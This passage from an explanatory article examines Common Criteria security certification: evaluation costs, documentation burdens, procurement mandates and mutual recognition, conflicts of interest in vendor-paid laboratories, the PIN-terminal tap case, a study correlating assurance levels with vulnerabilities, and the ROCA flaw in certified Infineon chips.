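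GAO plotted sample costs and durations for EAL2 to EAL4 evaluations, using data from laboratories. The chart's axes end at $350,000 and 25 months. Prices depended on the laboratory, the level and the vendor's choices. Some vendors paid for the evaluation of features that agencies didn't need. A vendor could save money by keeping the security functions in a few modules, because the evaluators might then have less of the product to examine.

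*NIAP chief touts Common Criteria* (Yasin, 2004) reported figures that the scheme's director, Jean Schaffer, had given in a conference talk. Testing at EAL2 cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months. Testing at EAL4 cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. Her upper figure for EAL4 is more than twice the top of GAO's scale, perhaps because GAO's sample did not include the most expensive evaluations.

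Vendors and laboratories also disagreed about how long an evaluation took. Laboratories counted from the signing of the contract to the end of testing, while vendors counted from their decision to seek a certificate until they received it, including the time spent choosing a laboratory and writing the documents. According to laboratory officials, vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could begin. If the gateway's vendor took that long, and the evaluation took the four to six months that Schaffer gave for EAL2, the vendor would wait ten months to a year, not counting negotiations.

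The scheme itself could also delay evaluations. In the 2005 fiscal year, it lost about ten of the reviewers who check laboratories' work, and each replacement needed one to two years of training. Meanwhile, the number of products in evaluation grew from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006.

NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly all products, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. GAO did not report how serious these flaws were. Vendors could also remove a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. They had to fix only the flaws in the remaining features, so customers could receive a certified product with a flaw that the laboratory had found.

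GAO concluded that nobody had measured whether the scheme was effective. The laboratories had records of flaws and fixes, but NIAP had not collected them because of the laboratories' confidentiality agreements with vendors. GAO recommended publishing summary figures, and the Department of Defense agreed. But in 2007 the department reported that NIAP had a tight budget and had given priority to reorganising its reviews and preparing to charge vendors for them. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

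### More recent figures

Patel writes that evaluations routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. These ranges agree with the figures from 2004 and 2006 but are too broad to show whether prices have risen.

Patel also cites cost data from the Malaysian scheme but doesn't give the numbers. The data come from a talk by Nurul Asha Binti Jeffridin, an analyst at CyberSecurity Malaysia. The programme of the 2025 International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC, 2025) lists her subject as the "escalating cost" of compliance in a fragmented certification landscape, but it gives no figures either.

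The organisers of the next conference advertised a workshop for product teams with the words "Costs escalate, timelines slip" (ICCC, 2026). They had a reason to emphasise these problems, since they were promoting the workshop as a way to fix them. The same programme includes a talk on a German scheme for certification in a fixed time, so at least one government has tried to make certification times predictable.

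None of this gives a vendor a current price for a particular level. The older ranges are a poor substitute because they apply to the American scheme before it stopped using levels.

### Which requirements call for which documents

Much of the vendor's own work goes into documents. The table lists the main ones, the level at which Common Criteria first requires each, and a typical change that makes it inaccurate.

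| Document | Assurance families | First required at | Becomes inaccurate when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional specification | ADV_FSP | EAL1 | An interface responds differently to an error |
| Installation and operating guidance | AGD_PRE, AGD_OPE | EAL1 | A menu or default setting changes |
| Identification of the version and its parts | ALC_CMC, ALC_CMS | EAL1 | The vendor rebuilds the firmware |
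| Security architecture and design | ADV_ARC, ADV_TDS | EAL2 | Developers move a function to another part of the product |
| The vendor's tests and their coverage | ATE_FUN, ATE_COV | EAL2 | Developers add or change an interface |
| Security of the development site | ALC_DVS | EAL3 | The team moves or starts working remotely |
| Source code and development tools | ADV_IMP, ALC_TAT | EAL4 | Developers change the code or the compiler |

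The vendor also has to write the security target, and any of these changes may affect it.

A careful developer would keep some of these documents anyway. If the gateway's programmers consult the functional specification when they change the login, they will notice an error in it and have a reason to correct it. But if a consultant wrote the specification for the laboratory, the programmers may never open it, because their work doesn't depend on it. It could then go out of date without anyone noticing until an evaluator reads it closely.

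Patel says the underlying mistake is treating evidence as a by-product of the work. Some companies have specialised in writing Common Criteria documents for more than twenty years. Hiring one can make sense for a vendor new to evaluations, but its developers still have to check the text against the product.

Laboratories have a similar burden. For each test, the evaluator needs recorded network traffic and screenshots that identify the test, the firmware and the settings. An evaluation can involve hundreds of tests, and a laboratory may be evaluating several products at once. Patel recommends storing the files in folders that follow the structure of the final report, so that evaluators don't have to search for evidence when they write the report.

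### When the target, the product and the guidance disagree

A small inconsistency between documents can cause a lot of work. Suppose the gateway's security target requires it to lock out a user after three failed logins, but the firmware allows five by default and the guidance doesn't tell the administrator to change the setting. An evaluator who follows the guidance and enters four wrong passwords will find that the gateway still accepts a fifth attempt.

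The vendor can correct this in three ways:

- Change the default in the firmware. The laboratory then has a new version to identify, and must decide which of its earlier tests it has to repeat.
- Add a step to the guidance. The evaluator has to follow the revised instructions, repeat the login test, and check that the setting survives a restart.
- Change the number in the security target to five, if the protection profile permits it. The laboratory and the scheme then have to review the amended document.

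The correction itself might take an engineer ten minutes. Most of the time and money goes into checking everything that depended on the old version, and both increase the later the evaluator finds the problem.

Patel therefore advises vendors to compare the product with every requirement in the profile before signing a contract, and estimates that this takes one engineer about a week. Vendors should start with the random number generator, because they may have to wait for documents from the chip's manufacturer and can do little to speed this up.

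### Paying again for new versions

A certificate applies to one version of a product, so a vendor who keeps improving the product has continuing costs. At the time of GAO's study, American vendors could have the new version evaluated in full or join a maintenance programme in which the scheme reviewed only the changes. Vendors who kept their documents up to date could expect later evaluations to be faster and cheaper.

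Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 complained that the products on the evaluated list were not the most current versions. *Under attack*, a 2007 Route Fifty article on the scheme's critics, reports that Wesley Higaki, who was in charge of product certification at the security company Symantec, blamed the requirement to submit a security target at the start, because some of the information for it was not available until late in development. He wanted a more abstract document that vendors could write earlier. NIAP's director at the time, Audrey Dale, replied that the scheme did not want to evaluate unfinished products.

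Both had a point, because an evaluator who starts early may have to repeat the work whenever the design changes, while one who waits for the finished product delays its sale to government. One vendor in GAO's study had entered evaluation before releasing its product, so an early start was possible in at least some cases.

Security patches make the problem more urgent, because owners must choose between keeping the certified version and fixing a known flaw. Schemes can extend a certificate to a patched version, but according to Patel they work more slowly than attackers do. Patel suggests designing products so that patches change the evaluated functions as little as possible, which makes each review smaller.

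### Whether the money should go to attacks instead

Alan Paller, director of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Route Fifty that evaluators were "testing the paperwork" and not the product. He would have accepted evaluations that cost $10,000 and took a few weeks, but he thought that if they cost millions, vendors should spend the money improving the product. Higaki said that Symantec was "just going through the motions".

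Paller exaggerated, because evaluators run their own tests even at EAL1. According to Yasin, Schaffer said that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30 per cent of the products, and that vendors had added or extended security features in about 40 per cent. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed products, and one of them expected the improvements to carry over to unevaluated products. Laboratory officials had seen vendors adopt test methods and documentation practices from evaluations as part of their normal quality control.

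Nine agencies told GAO that the evaluation process had given them thorough and accurate product documentation, and eleven said that having evaluated products available had helped them decide what to buy.

These benefits are real, but the people who reported them mostly ran the scheme, worked for laboratories or had already paid for evaluations. They also don't answer Paller's better argument, that the same money might have removed more flaws if vendors had spent it differently. Checking this would require knowing how many flaws evaluators found by reading documents, how many they found by testing, and how much each activity cost. NIAP did not even collect the number of flaws found.

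One laboratory told GAO that it had found documentation faults in all 90 products it had evaluated. Some faults matter a great deal, such as a missing instruction that leaves remote login open, while others affect only a design description that no customer sees. Correcting a design description improves security only if it helps an evaluator understand the product well enough to find a weakness. This is more likely at EAL4, where evaluators use the design and source code to plan attacks, than in an evaluation that relies on a search for published flaws.

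A vendor whose product faces skilled attackers may need to pay for both an evaluation and deeper adversarial testing. Patel advises buying the testing under a separate contract, because an evaluation against a basic attacker won't provide it.

### Who is priced out

An evaluation costs about the same whether the vendor sells a hundred gateways or ten thousand. If it costs $150,000, which is within Schaffer's range for EAL2, a vendor that sells a hundred has to recover $1,500 on each gateway, while one that sells ten thousand has to recover only $15. The small vendor probably also has fewer people who can write the documents and less money to cover its expenses while it waits for the certificate. Large vendors can use what they learn on many products.

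The same calculation discourages vendors from seeking high levels. Of 186 validated products that Route Fifty counted, 90 were at EAL2, 53 were at EAL4, and only 5 were above EAL4. Cost probably explains part of this, although many buyers had no use for a higher level.

Specialised products have a similar problem because they have few buyers. *The Price to Pay* (2012), by the laboratory atsec, points out that international recognition lets a vendor spread the cost over sales in many countries. When an evaluation falls outside the recognition arrangement, the customer who demands it bears the whole cost.

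Schemes list only evaluated products, so there is little record of vendors who couldn't afford an evaluation. Seven of the 18 agencies in GAO's survey said that products they needed were missing from the list. GAO did not ask whether cost had kept those products out, but a small company would have had good reason not to apply unless it expected the certificate to bring in enough government sales.

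## Procurement rules, mutual recognition and who pays the laboratory

Vendors pay for evaluations mainly because some customers are not allowed to buy a product without one. Patel writes that a certificate determines "what can be sold, and to whom". In the United States, these customers are the departments that run national security systems, which hold classified information or support intelligence work.

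### The American purchasing rule

In January 2000 the US government committee now called the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) issued NSTISSP No. 11, a policy on buying commercial products for national security systems. It covered security products, such as firewalls, and ordinary products with security functions, such as operating systems. According to CNSS's *NSTISSP No. 11, Revised Fact Sheet* (2003), departments had to give preference to evaluated products from 1 January 2001 and could buy only evaluated products from 1 July 2002. A product could qualify through the American scheme, the international recognition arrangement, or NIST's validation programme for cryptography.

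CNSS expected evaluation to provide only "some assurances that these products perform as advertised". Departments still had to integrate the products properly and have the complete system approved.

The committee ruled out blanket waivers but allowed deferrals. A department could buy an unevaluated product for one specific use, normally for no more than a year, and never if the product was for encryption. The department had to explain why no evaluated product would do and supply evidence that this one was adequate. It also had to require the vendor, as a condition of the purchase, to submit the product for evaluation, so deferrals also brought work to the laboratories. If the product later failed the evaluation, the committee recommended removing it, but the department's chief information officer could accept the risk and keep it.

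The fact sheet sets no minimum assurance level. A department could ask for a high one, but a vendor who only wanted to satisfy the policy could choose a low one.

The committee revised the policy in June 2013, and it is now CNSS Policy No. 11. According to an NSA brochure (2023), the policy gives preference to solutions that layer two or more evaluated commercial products. Products that complete an evaluation go on NIAP's list of products approved for purchase by the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and by other users of national security systems.

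The NSA also keeps a list of components for commercial solutions that protect classified information. The NSA's *CSfC Components List* requires vendors to build each product to a protection profile approved by the US government, and the NSA will not list a product until NIAP has listed it. These rules apply whether the laboratory is American or foreign. Since NIAP also requires exact conformance, a vendor can no longer satisfy the American rule by choosing a low assurance level or leaving out an awkward threat.

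For other federal systems, the 2003 policy only invited departments to consider evaluated products.

### Rules in Europe and in banking

In Europe, passport authorities and banks usually require certified chips in their contracts, and EU law requires certification of some devices, including those that create the most trusted kind of electronic signature.

Businesses and consumers declined to buy the signature devices covered by the EU's old Electronic Signature Directive. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation* (2009), report that the protection profiles for these devices were aimed at smart cards after vigorous lobbying by vendors. A smart card has no screen, so malicious software on the owner's computer can show one document and send the card another to sign. The directive also presumed that signatures from these devices were valid, which, on Anderson and Fuloria's reading,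 made the owner liable for any signature that appeared to come from the device. The EU replaced the directive in 2014 with a regulation that kept the certification requirement.

An industry can also mandate evaluation. British banks decide which card terminals shops may install, and their trade association, UK Finance (2024), requires each terminal to pass an evaluation that uses the Common Criteria methodology.

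### What countries accept from each other

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), which has more than thirty member countries, is meant to spare vendors a separate evaluation in each country where they sell. Some members run schemes that issue certificates, and the others only accept them. According to the Common Criteria portal, each member "should recognise" the certificates that another member's scheme has authorised, but may decline for a particular application if recognition would conflict with national law or an official obligation.

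Recognition means that a country treats the foreign evaluation as properly done, but it does not oblige anyone to buy the product. For example, if a gateway passed evaluation abroad against a security target its vendor wrote from scratch, the United States could recognise the certificate, but the NSA would still leave the gateway off its components list.

The first version of the arrangement, from May 2000, covered certificates up to EAL4. The members ratified a narrower text on 8 September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary by BSI, the German cybersecurity authority, the 2014 text covers two kinds of product certificate. One kind is based on a collaborative protection profile, which an international group wrote and the vendor followed strictly. The other uses assurance components no higher than those in EAL2, with or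 without the family for handling reported flaws. Certificates issued before the change remain recognised.

Suppose the gateway's vendor obtains an EAL4 certificate in Germany. Other members have to recognise it only as far as EAL2, so they need not recognise the source code review or the harder vulnerability analysis that the vendor paid for.

A plausible reason for the limit is that higher levels depend more on the evaluators' skill, which is hard to judge from another country.

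European governments, whose smart card makers needed recognition at high assurance levels, kept a separate agreement. SOG-IS (1999), a group of European government security bodies, agreed to recognise certificates if the evaluation and certification had been carried out "in a duly professional manner" using agreed, public criteria. A 2010 version limited general recognition to EAL4 and allowed higher levels only in fields where national schemes had shown the necessary expertise, chiefly smart cards and similar hardware.

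### The European scheme and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has since replaced its members' national schemes with a common one, EUCC. The European Commission created it by Implementing Regulation 2024/482, which has applied since 27 February 2025. A certificate issued in one member state is legally valid in all of them. The scheme's "substantial" and "high" labels depend on the vulnerability analysis, as described earlier.

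An EUCC certificate normally lasts no more than five years, and the vendor also has duties after certification. A vendor who learns of a possible vulnerability must analyse its impact on the certified product and report the result to the body that issued the certificate. If the flaw matters and the vendor can fix it, the vendor must propose a remedy for the certification body to review. If nobody can fix it, the body withdraws the certificate. This partly answers the complaint that a certificate describes a product at only one moment, but it depends on the vendor's own analysis of the flaw.

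Certification under EUCC is voluntary unless another law requires it. The most important such law could be the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security requirements for nearly all products with digital elements sold in the EU. Its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most of its other duties on 11 December 2027. Under the act, a European certificate can count as evidence of conformity with the requirements it covers. The act also lets the Commission make certification mandatory for a short list of critical products, which includes smart cards and smart meter gateways. If it does, vendors of these products will need a certificate to sell to anyone in the EU, including private customers.

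In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, the law under which it created EUCC. The revision is meant to get new schemes written faster and to let organisations certify their security practices as well as their products. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to it.

### The vendor chooses the laboratory, and someone else bears the loss

All these rules rely on a laboratory that the vendor chooses and pays. GAO found that, at the time of its study, American vendors could pick any of ten accredited laboratories and negotiate the price.

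In 1970 a Defense Science Board report edited by Willis Ware recommended that experts acting for the authority responsible for a system should inspect and test it for as long as that authority thought necessary. The Orange Book followed this model, and the NSA evaluated products itself. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) compares the report with later practice and identifies a clear conflict of interest in the change to commercial laboratories, since a vendor will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner.

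Anderson and Fuloria explain the economic background using George Akerlof's model of a town with 100 used cars for sale, of which 50 are reliable and worth $2,000 and 50 are "lemons" worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which are which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody with a good car wants to sell at that price, so the good cars disappear from the market and the price falls towards $1,000. Certification could prevent this by letting sellers prove that their cars are good. For this to work, the certificate must cost the seller of a good product less than it costs the seller of a bad one, because otherwise sellers of bad products will buy it too.

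Ben Edelman found that websites with one privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as randomly chosen sites. The operators of bad sites apparently found it cheaper to buy the seal than to change their behaviour. Common Criteria evaluations are far more thorough, so the figure doesn't apply to them, but the study shows that a certificate can attract untrustworthy applicants.

Anderson and Fuloria also worry about moral hazard. If one party guards a system and another pays when it fails, the first has too little reason to guard it well. Their example is European banks, which introduced smart cards with PINs and then told customers who disputed a payment that they must have been careless or complicit, because someone had used their PIN. According to Murdoch and colleagues, banks ask courts to accept certification as evidence that the customer was at fault, but often don't disclose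 the certification reports. When they don't, the customer's expert can't find out what the laboratory tested.

Card fraud in the UK rose by half in the three years after the change. Anderson and Fuloria attribute this to the shift of liability, but they don't separate its effects from those of other causes, such as the growth of online shopping.

### The PIN-entry device and the paperclip

One of the certificates that banks relied on covered the terminal where a customer inserts a card and types a PIN. Researchers at Cambridge bought the two most popular British models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, on eBay. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, a summary by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, describes the results.

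The terminals had lid switches, sensor meshes and hardware set in epoxy, but these mostly protected the banks' secrets and left the line between the terminal and the customer's card exposed. British banks had chosen cheaper cards that could not encrypt a PIN, so the PIN and the card details crossed this line in readable form. With the Ingenico, an attacker only had to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto the line. A compartment at the back had room to hide the recording equipment, which cost a couple of hundred pounds. With the recorded data, a criminal could copy the card's magnetic stripe and withdraw cash abroad.

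The protection profile required these terminals either to detect such a tap with high probability or to respond so that it did no harm. According to Anderson and Fuloria, tampering with a single terminal was supposed to cost at least $25,000.

The Ingenico terminal never had a Common Criteria certificate, although vendors advertised it as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation and Patel calls it certified. A laboratory licensed to carry out such evaluations examined it against a profile written by the banking industry and sent its report to APACS, the British banks' trade association at the time, which approved the terminal. No national scheme reviewed the work. GCHQ, the agency in charge of the British scheme, disclaimed responsibility because the terminal had been "evaluated" but not "certified". Visa had approved both the Ingenico and Dione terminals under its own rules, and the Dione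 had no other approval.

The researchers asked for the laboratories' names and reports. APACS refused both in its written answers, citing confidentiality agreements. It said the evaluation had not failed, since the devices had passed "against the stated attack potential", and that the evaluators had found no specific vulnerability that needed further protection. VeriFone (2008), which made the Dione, also treated the laboratory's name and the report as confidential.

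APACS added that it knew of no credible evaluation process that made such reports public. It was right about the detailed technical report, but a national scheme would have published a certification report naming the laboratory, and this terminal had no certification report.

APACS also disputed the danger, arguing that the attack took more effort than the researchers thought, that inspections and fraud monitoring would catch a tapped terminal, and that criminals had easier methods. It said terminal tampering had led to some fraud, but not by this method and only in minimal numbers. The researchers replied that defendants in cases then before the courts were accused of stealing eight-figure sums with tampered terminals, and Murdoch and colleagues later wrote that criminals had been using similar attacks on this model before the research appeared. An outsider can't settle the question without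 the figures, which APACS said it could not release. APACS left the terminals in use, though it said shops could no longer install new ones.

When APACS was asked whether the laboratory should lose its licence, it answered that only the national scheme could revoke the licence. But the scheme had not seen the evaluation, and APACS would not tell the researchers which laboratory had done it, so they could not name a laboratory in a complaint.

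The terminal skipped the final review, so the case is weaker evidence against Common Criteria certification than people often assume, though a scheme's reviewers might also have missed the exposed line. Still, a licensed laboratory passed a product with a serious flaw that was cheap to exploit, and the words "Common Criteria" could be used in advertising without the controls that are supposed to back them. Anderson and Fuloria blame the agencies for failing to protect their brand.

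The banks have since changed the procedure. According to UK Finance's *Card terminal security and accessibility*, a terminal now needs a security certificate from Common.SECC, a consortium that the UK formed with the German Banking Industry Committee. Common.SECC still uses Common Criteria but examines the whole terminal, whereas the earlier tests focused mainly on the PIN-entry device.

### How far supervision corrects the incentives

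A properly certified product has protections that the Ingenico terminal lacked. The laboratory must be accredited, the scheme reviews each evaluation before issuing a certificate, and the laboratory needs the scheme to accept its reports if it wants to stay in business.

Accreditation involves regular audits of the laboratory's staff, methods and equipment. It keeps out laboratories that can't do the work. But the auditors don't repeat the evaluations, so they may not notice if an evaluator spent two days searching for weaknesses when ten would have been sensible.

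Review by the scheme is the better safeguard, because it covers every product and the reviewers don't depend on the vendor for their income. It works best where the evidence is definite, as with the three missing cipher suites. Reviewers have more trouble telling a thorough search for unknown flaws that found nothing from a lazy one, especially if both laboratories write careful reports. Schemes can also run short of reviewers, as the American one did when GAO studied it.

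A laboratory will lose time and eventually customers if the scheme keeps sending its reports back. But those customers are vendors, and Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards have complained of losing business because of those standards. A reputation for strictness would help a laboratory more if buyers asked which laboratory had evaluated a product, but a buyer who only needs to find the product on an approved list has no reason to ask.

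A scheme's last resort is to revoke a laboratory's licence. Neither Anderson and Fuloria nor Murdoch and colleagues knew of any laboratory that had lost its licence, regardless of how many flaws people later found in products it had passed. Schemes may be unwilling to punish laboratories, or they may correct problems earlier, through warnings, audits and rejected reports, so that revocation is rarely necessary. They could show which explanation is right by publishing how often they reject a laboratory's work.

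Anderson and Fuloria describe a case in which a government had a reason not to challenge an evaluation. In the late 1990s the British and German governments opposed French proposals for digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, because they considered the proposals insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government could then either accept the proposals or challenge a laboratory it had licensed itself, and it accepted them. The account comes from Anderson's textbook, and one case can't establish a pattern, but the same conflict would arise for any government that both licenses laboratories and relies on confidence in their certificates.

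Going back to government evaluators would remove the laboratory's dependence on vendors but bring back older problems. Under the Orange Book, a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the process. The process often took two or three years, and certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market. A less drastic reform would keep commercial laboratories, but the scheme would assign them and vendors would pay into a common fund. Laboratories would then have no reason to please a particular vendor, although the scheme would have to find a suitable laboratory for each product.

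### Why a mandate can reward the cheapest certificate

Suppose two vendors each sell a gateway to the government. One gateway is sound, and the other has serious flaws that would cost $200,000 to repair. An evaluation, including preparation, costs either vendor $150,000. A strict laboratory has an 80 per cent chance of finding the flaws, and a lax one 10 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives.

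| | Strict laboratory | Lax laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost for the sound gateway | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected cost for the flawed gateway | $310,000 | $170,000 |
| Chance that the flaws reach customers | 20% | 90% |

At both laboratories, the certificate costs the good vendor less than it costs the vendor with the flawed gateway, as Anderson and Fuloria's condition requires. But the difference is $160,000 at the strict laboratory and $20,000 at the lax one, and the vendor with the flawed gateway chooses the laboratory. If a certificate opens a government market worth $1 million in profit, that vendor would apply even at the strict laboratory, but it saves $140,000 on average by going to the lax one. Both gateways then appear on the same list, and a department that must buy from the list can't tell which one is flawed.

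If the strict laboratory were the only one available, the mandate would still not keep the flawed vendor out, but it would probably force the vendor to make the repair. The benefit to buyers therefore depends almost entirely on how thoroughly the least demanding laboratory examines products. A larger market leads more vendors to apply but does not make any laboratory stricter.

The strict laboratory becomes the better choice if the vendor expects a later breach to cost it more, in lost customers or damages, than repairing the flaws. Most of the vendors that GAO visited thought evaluation had improved their development, so not all of them look for the easiest pass.

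Published tests also limit how much effort a lax laboratory can save, because it can't easily skip a prescribed step. It can still search less thoroughly for unknown flaws.

A mandate also makes it profitable to influence the requirements. Anderson and Fuloria describe American standards for high-security locks that required a lock to resist picking for a given time but did not cover "bumping", in which someone inserts a specially cut key and taps it with a soft hammer. Most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to open with such techniques. Anderson and Fuloria write that the lock makers had, in effect, written the standards and tested against threats they could handle. A strict laboratory would not have helped, because every lock that passed had met the standard.

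Anderson and Fuloria expected better results from certification of industrial control systems, the equipment that runs power stations and refineries. Companies that own such plants bear the loss if a saboteur succeeds, know their systems well and are large enough to make demands. Shell, for example, had agreed to push for one private certificate in its purchasing requirements. Anderson and Fuloria wanted these owners to lead the certification and choose among competing certifiers, and they advised against imposing Common Criteria on the industry. ABB, which makes control systems, funded Fuloria's research and had an interest in avoiding a costly mandate. The recommendation also depends on buyers who can judge a certifier's work, and most government departments that buy from an approved list do so because they lack that ability.

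## Whether certified products turn out to be more secure

If evaluation improves security, certified products should have fewer or less serious vulnerabilities than similar unevaluated products. GAO found in 2006 that nobody had measured this. The most extensive attempt since then is probably *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), which compared the products on the official Common Criteria portal with public vulnerability records and covered 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. According to its review of earlier work, a 2014 study had covered only EAL4+ products and matched vulnerabilities to them by hand.

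### Matching certificates to known vulnerabilities

The vulnerability records came from the National Vulnerability Database, where NIST lists publicly reported flaws and the products and versions they affect. Product names in the database often differ from those on certificates, so the researchers wrote a program to match them. It accepted a match only if the vendor was the same, the main version numbers agreed and the product names were similar enough. A flaw recorded for version 5.1 of a product would also count against version 5.1.2.

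Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89 per cent were correct. This measures how often the program made a false match, but not how many true matches it missed. The program linked only 684 certificates, or 13 per cent, to any product in the database, and some flaws never get an entry there. The researchers therefore treat their count as a lower bound.

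They found 3,114 vulnerabilities in all, with at least one for 88 active and 274 archived certificates. The most common kind was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data. The kinds of flaw were similar to those other researchers had found in open-source software.

About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. People keep studying a product for years after an evaluation ends, and flaws are also found in uncertified products after release, so this doesn't show that the laboratories were careless.

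The other 41 per cent were public before certification, but the vendor may have fixed a given flaw in the evaluated product without changing the main version number, and the public documents don't list which fixes a product contains. A flaw may also lie outside the target of evaluation. The program couldn't account for this boundary, so it counted flaws anywhere in the product. The researchers acknowledge that this is technically an error, though they believe it generally matches what buyers expect a certificate to cover.

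The researchers left smart cards out of the rest of the analysis. The program had found only two distinct vulnerabilities in certified cards, affecting 23 certificates, and the researchers concluded that the smart card industry doesn't use the database as its main way of reporting flaws. Including the cards would have made them look almost flawless, but leaving them out means the results provide little evidence about the products that most often reach high assurance levels.

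### What the correlations mean

The researchers next tested whether products that were evaluated more rigorously had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They counted only vulnerabilities that became public while the product's certificate was valid, and measured severity on the usual scale from 0 to 10.

The analysis used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of products on two scales and ignores the distances between them. This suits assurance levels, because EAL4 is higher than EAL2 but not twice as high. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if they are exactly opposite, and close to 0 if ranks on one scale don't tend to rise or fall with ranks on the other.

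Suppose four products, at EAL1 to EAL4, have average severities of 9, 7, 8 and 5. Ranked from least to most severe, they come fourth, second, third and first. Their ranks on the two scales differ by 3, 0, 0 and 3, and the squares add up to 18. If there are no ties, the coefficient for *n* products is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)). In this example it is 1 − 108/60, or −0.8, so higher levels strongly tend to go with lower severity.

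The real correlations were much weaker.

| Assurance requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Control of product versions (ALC_CMC) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Parts under version control (ALC_CMS) | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Coverage of the vendor's tests (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
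| Independent tests (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification (ADV_FSP) | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Security objectives (ASE_OBJ) | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Security requirements (ASE_REQ) | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Handling of reported flaws (ALC_FLR) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The assurance level had almost no relation to the number of vulnerabilities. Its correlation with severity was moderate at best (−0.28). Squaring that figure shows that the level accounted for roughly 8 per cent of the variation in the severity ranks.

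The near-zero results for the number of vulnerabilities are hard to interpret. The calculation for the assurance level used 2,927 certificates, and at least 2,565 of them had no recorded vulnerability. These all tie for the lowest rank, which pushes the coefficient towards zero. Many may be in this group only because the program couldn't find them in the database.

The severity results are based on far fewer products, because a product with no vulnerabilities has no average severity. Judging by the published p-values, this calculation included about 190 products.

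### Why the correlations can't show that evaluation helped

Products certified at higher levels may have less severe flaws because evaluators find the worst ones and vendors fix them before certification. This would fit what officials and vendors told GAO about fixes made during evaluations. But the same correlation could arise even if evaluation had no effect.

The type of product is one possible reason. A flaw exploitable over the internet usually gets a higher severity score than one that requires physical access. If the products at high levels tend to be small devices with few connections, their flaws will have lower average severity whatever the laboratory does.

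Researchers also scrutinise some products more than others. Thousands of people look for flaws in a popular operating system, while there may be nobody looking for them in a specialised product sold to a few ministries. Careful vendors may also be more willing to apply for a high evaluation level, in which case their products would have been more secure even without the evaluation.

The strongest correlations in the table are for version control. Labelling versions correctly seems unlikely to prevent severe flaws better than searching for vulnerabilities does. Assurance levels bundle these requirements, so a product with strict version control usually also had a demanding vulnerability analysis, and the correlations don't isolate the effect of either. Strict version control may also be a sign of a well-organised vendor.

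The positive figures for ALC_FLR mean that products whose vendors had better procedures for handling reported flaws had slightly more recorded vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues wrote that they had encountered no positive association, but they tested only for negative ones. Their p-value of 0.994 for the number of vulnerabilities implies that a test in the other direction would have given about 0.006, below their threshold of 0.01. A likely explanation for the association is that vendors who handle reports well also publish more of them, in which case a long list of known flaws can be a sign of good practice.

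### The ROCA flaw in certified chips

The figures leave out smart cards, but these can have security flaws even when certified. A flaw called ROCA affected chips made by Infineon, a German manufacturer, that had been certified at EAL5+.

The chips generated keys for RSA, a method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key starts with two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, whose product, *N*, is public. Anyone who can work out *p* and *q* from *N* can sign documents as the owner of the key, but finding them should be practically impossible when the numbers are large.

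A device normally finds a prime by picking random numbers and testing each one until it finds one that is prime. This is slow on a smart card. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the company used a faster method called Fast Prime, which dated from 2000 and came into use about ten years later.

Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that every prime from Infineon's software library had the form

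*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is the product of the first several dozen primes or more, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*. The chip chose only *k* and *a* at random. A number of this form is never divisible by any of the primes that divide *M*, so it is more likely to be prime, and the chip needs fewer attempts to find one.

But there are far too few numbers of this form. A 512-bit RSA key uses 256-bit primes. In Infineon's version, *k* had 37 bits and *a* had 62, so each prime contained only 99 bits of randomness.

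An attacker could exploit this in three steps:

1. Recognise a weak key. The public number *N* also leaves a remainder that is a power of 65537 when divided by *M*. A laptop can check this in microseconds, and a key from another source would almost never pass by chance.
2. Reduce the guessing. For a common 2048-bit key, trying every value of *a* would take about 2^254 attempts, according to Ansper and Buldas (2017), in *Attacks against RSA and its Implementations*. The researchers replaced *M* with a smaller number that divides it, which left about 2^34 possibilities, or 17 billion.
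3. Calculate the rest. Each guess gives the attacker partial information about *p*. If the guess is right, a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996 recovers the whole prime. Each attempt takes about a fifth of a second.

In the worst case this would take one processor core about 140 years, but an attacker could split the work among a thousand cores and finish in less than two months. Nemec and colleagues estimated that renting the computers would cost up to $40,305 for a 2048-bit key and $76 for a 1024-bit key. The attacker needs only the public key, not physical access to the card.

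### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents, vote online and log in to nearly 5,000 public and private services. Nemec and colleagues checked the keys of 130,152 randomly selected citizens and found that 55 per cent were vulnerable. All 4,414 keys they sampled from e-residents, foreigners with an Estonian digital identity, were vulnerable too.

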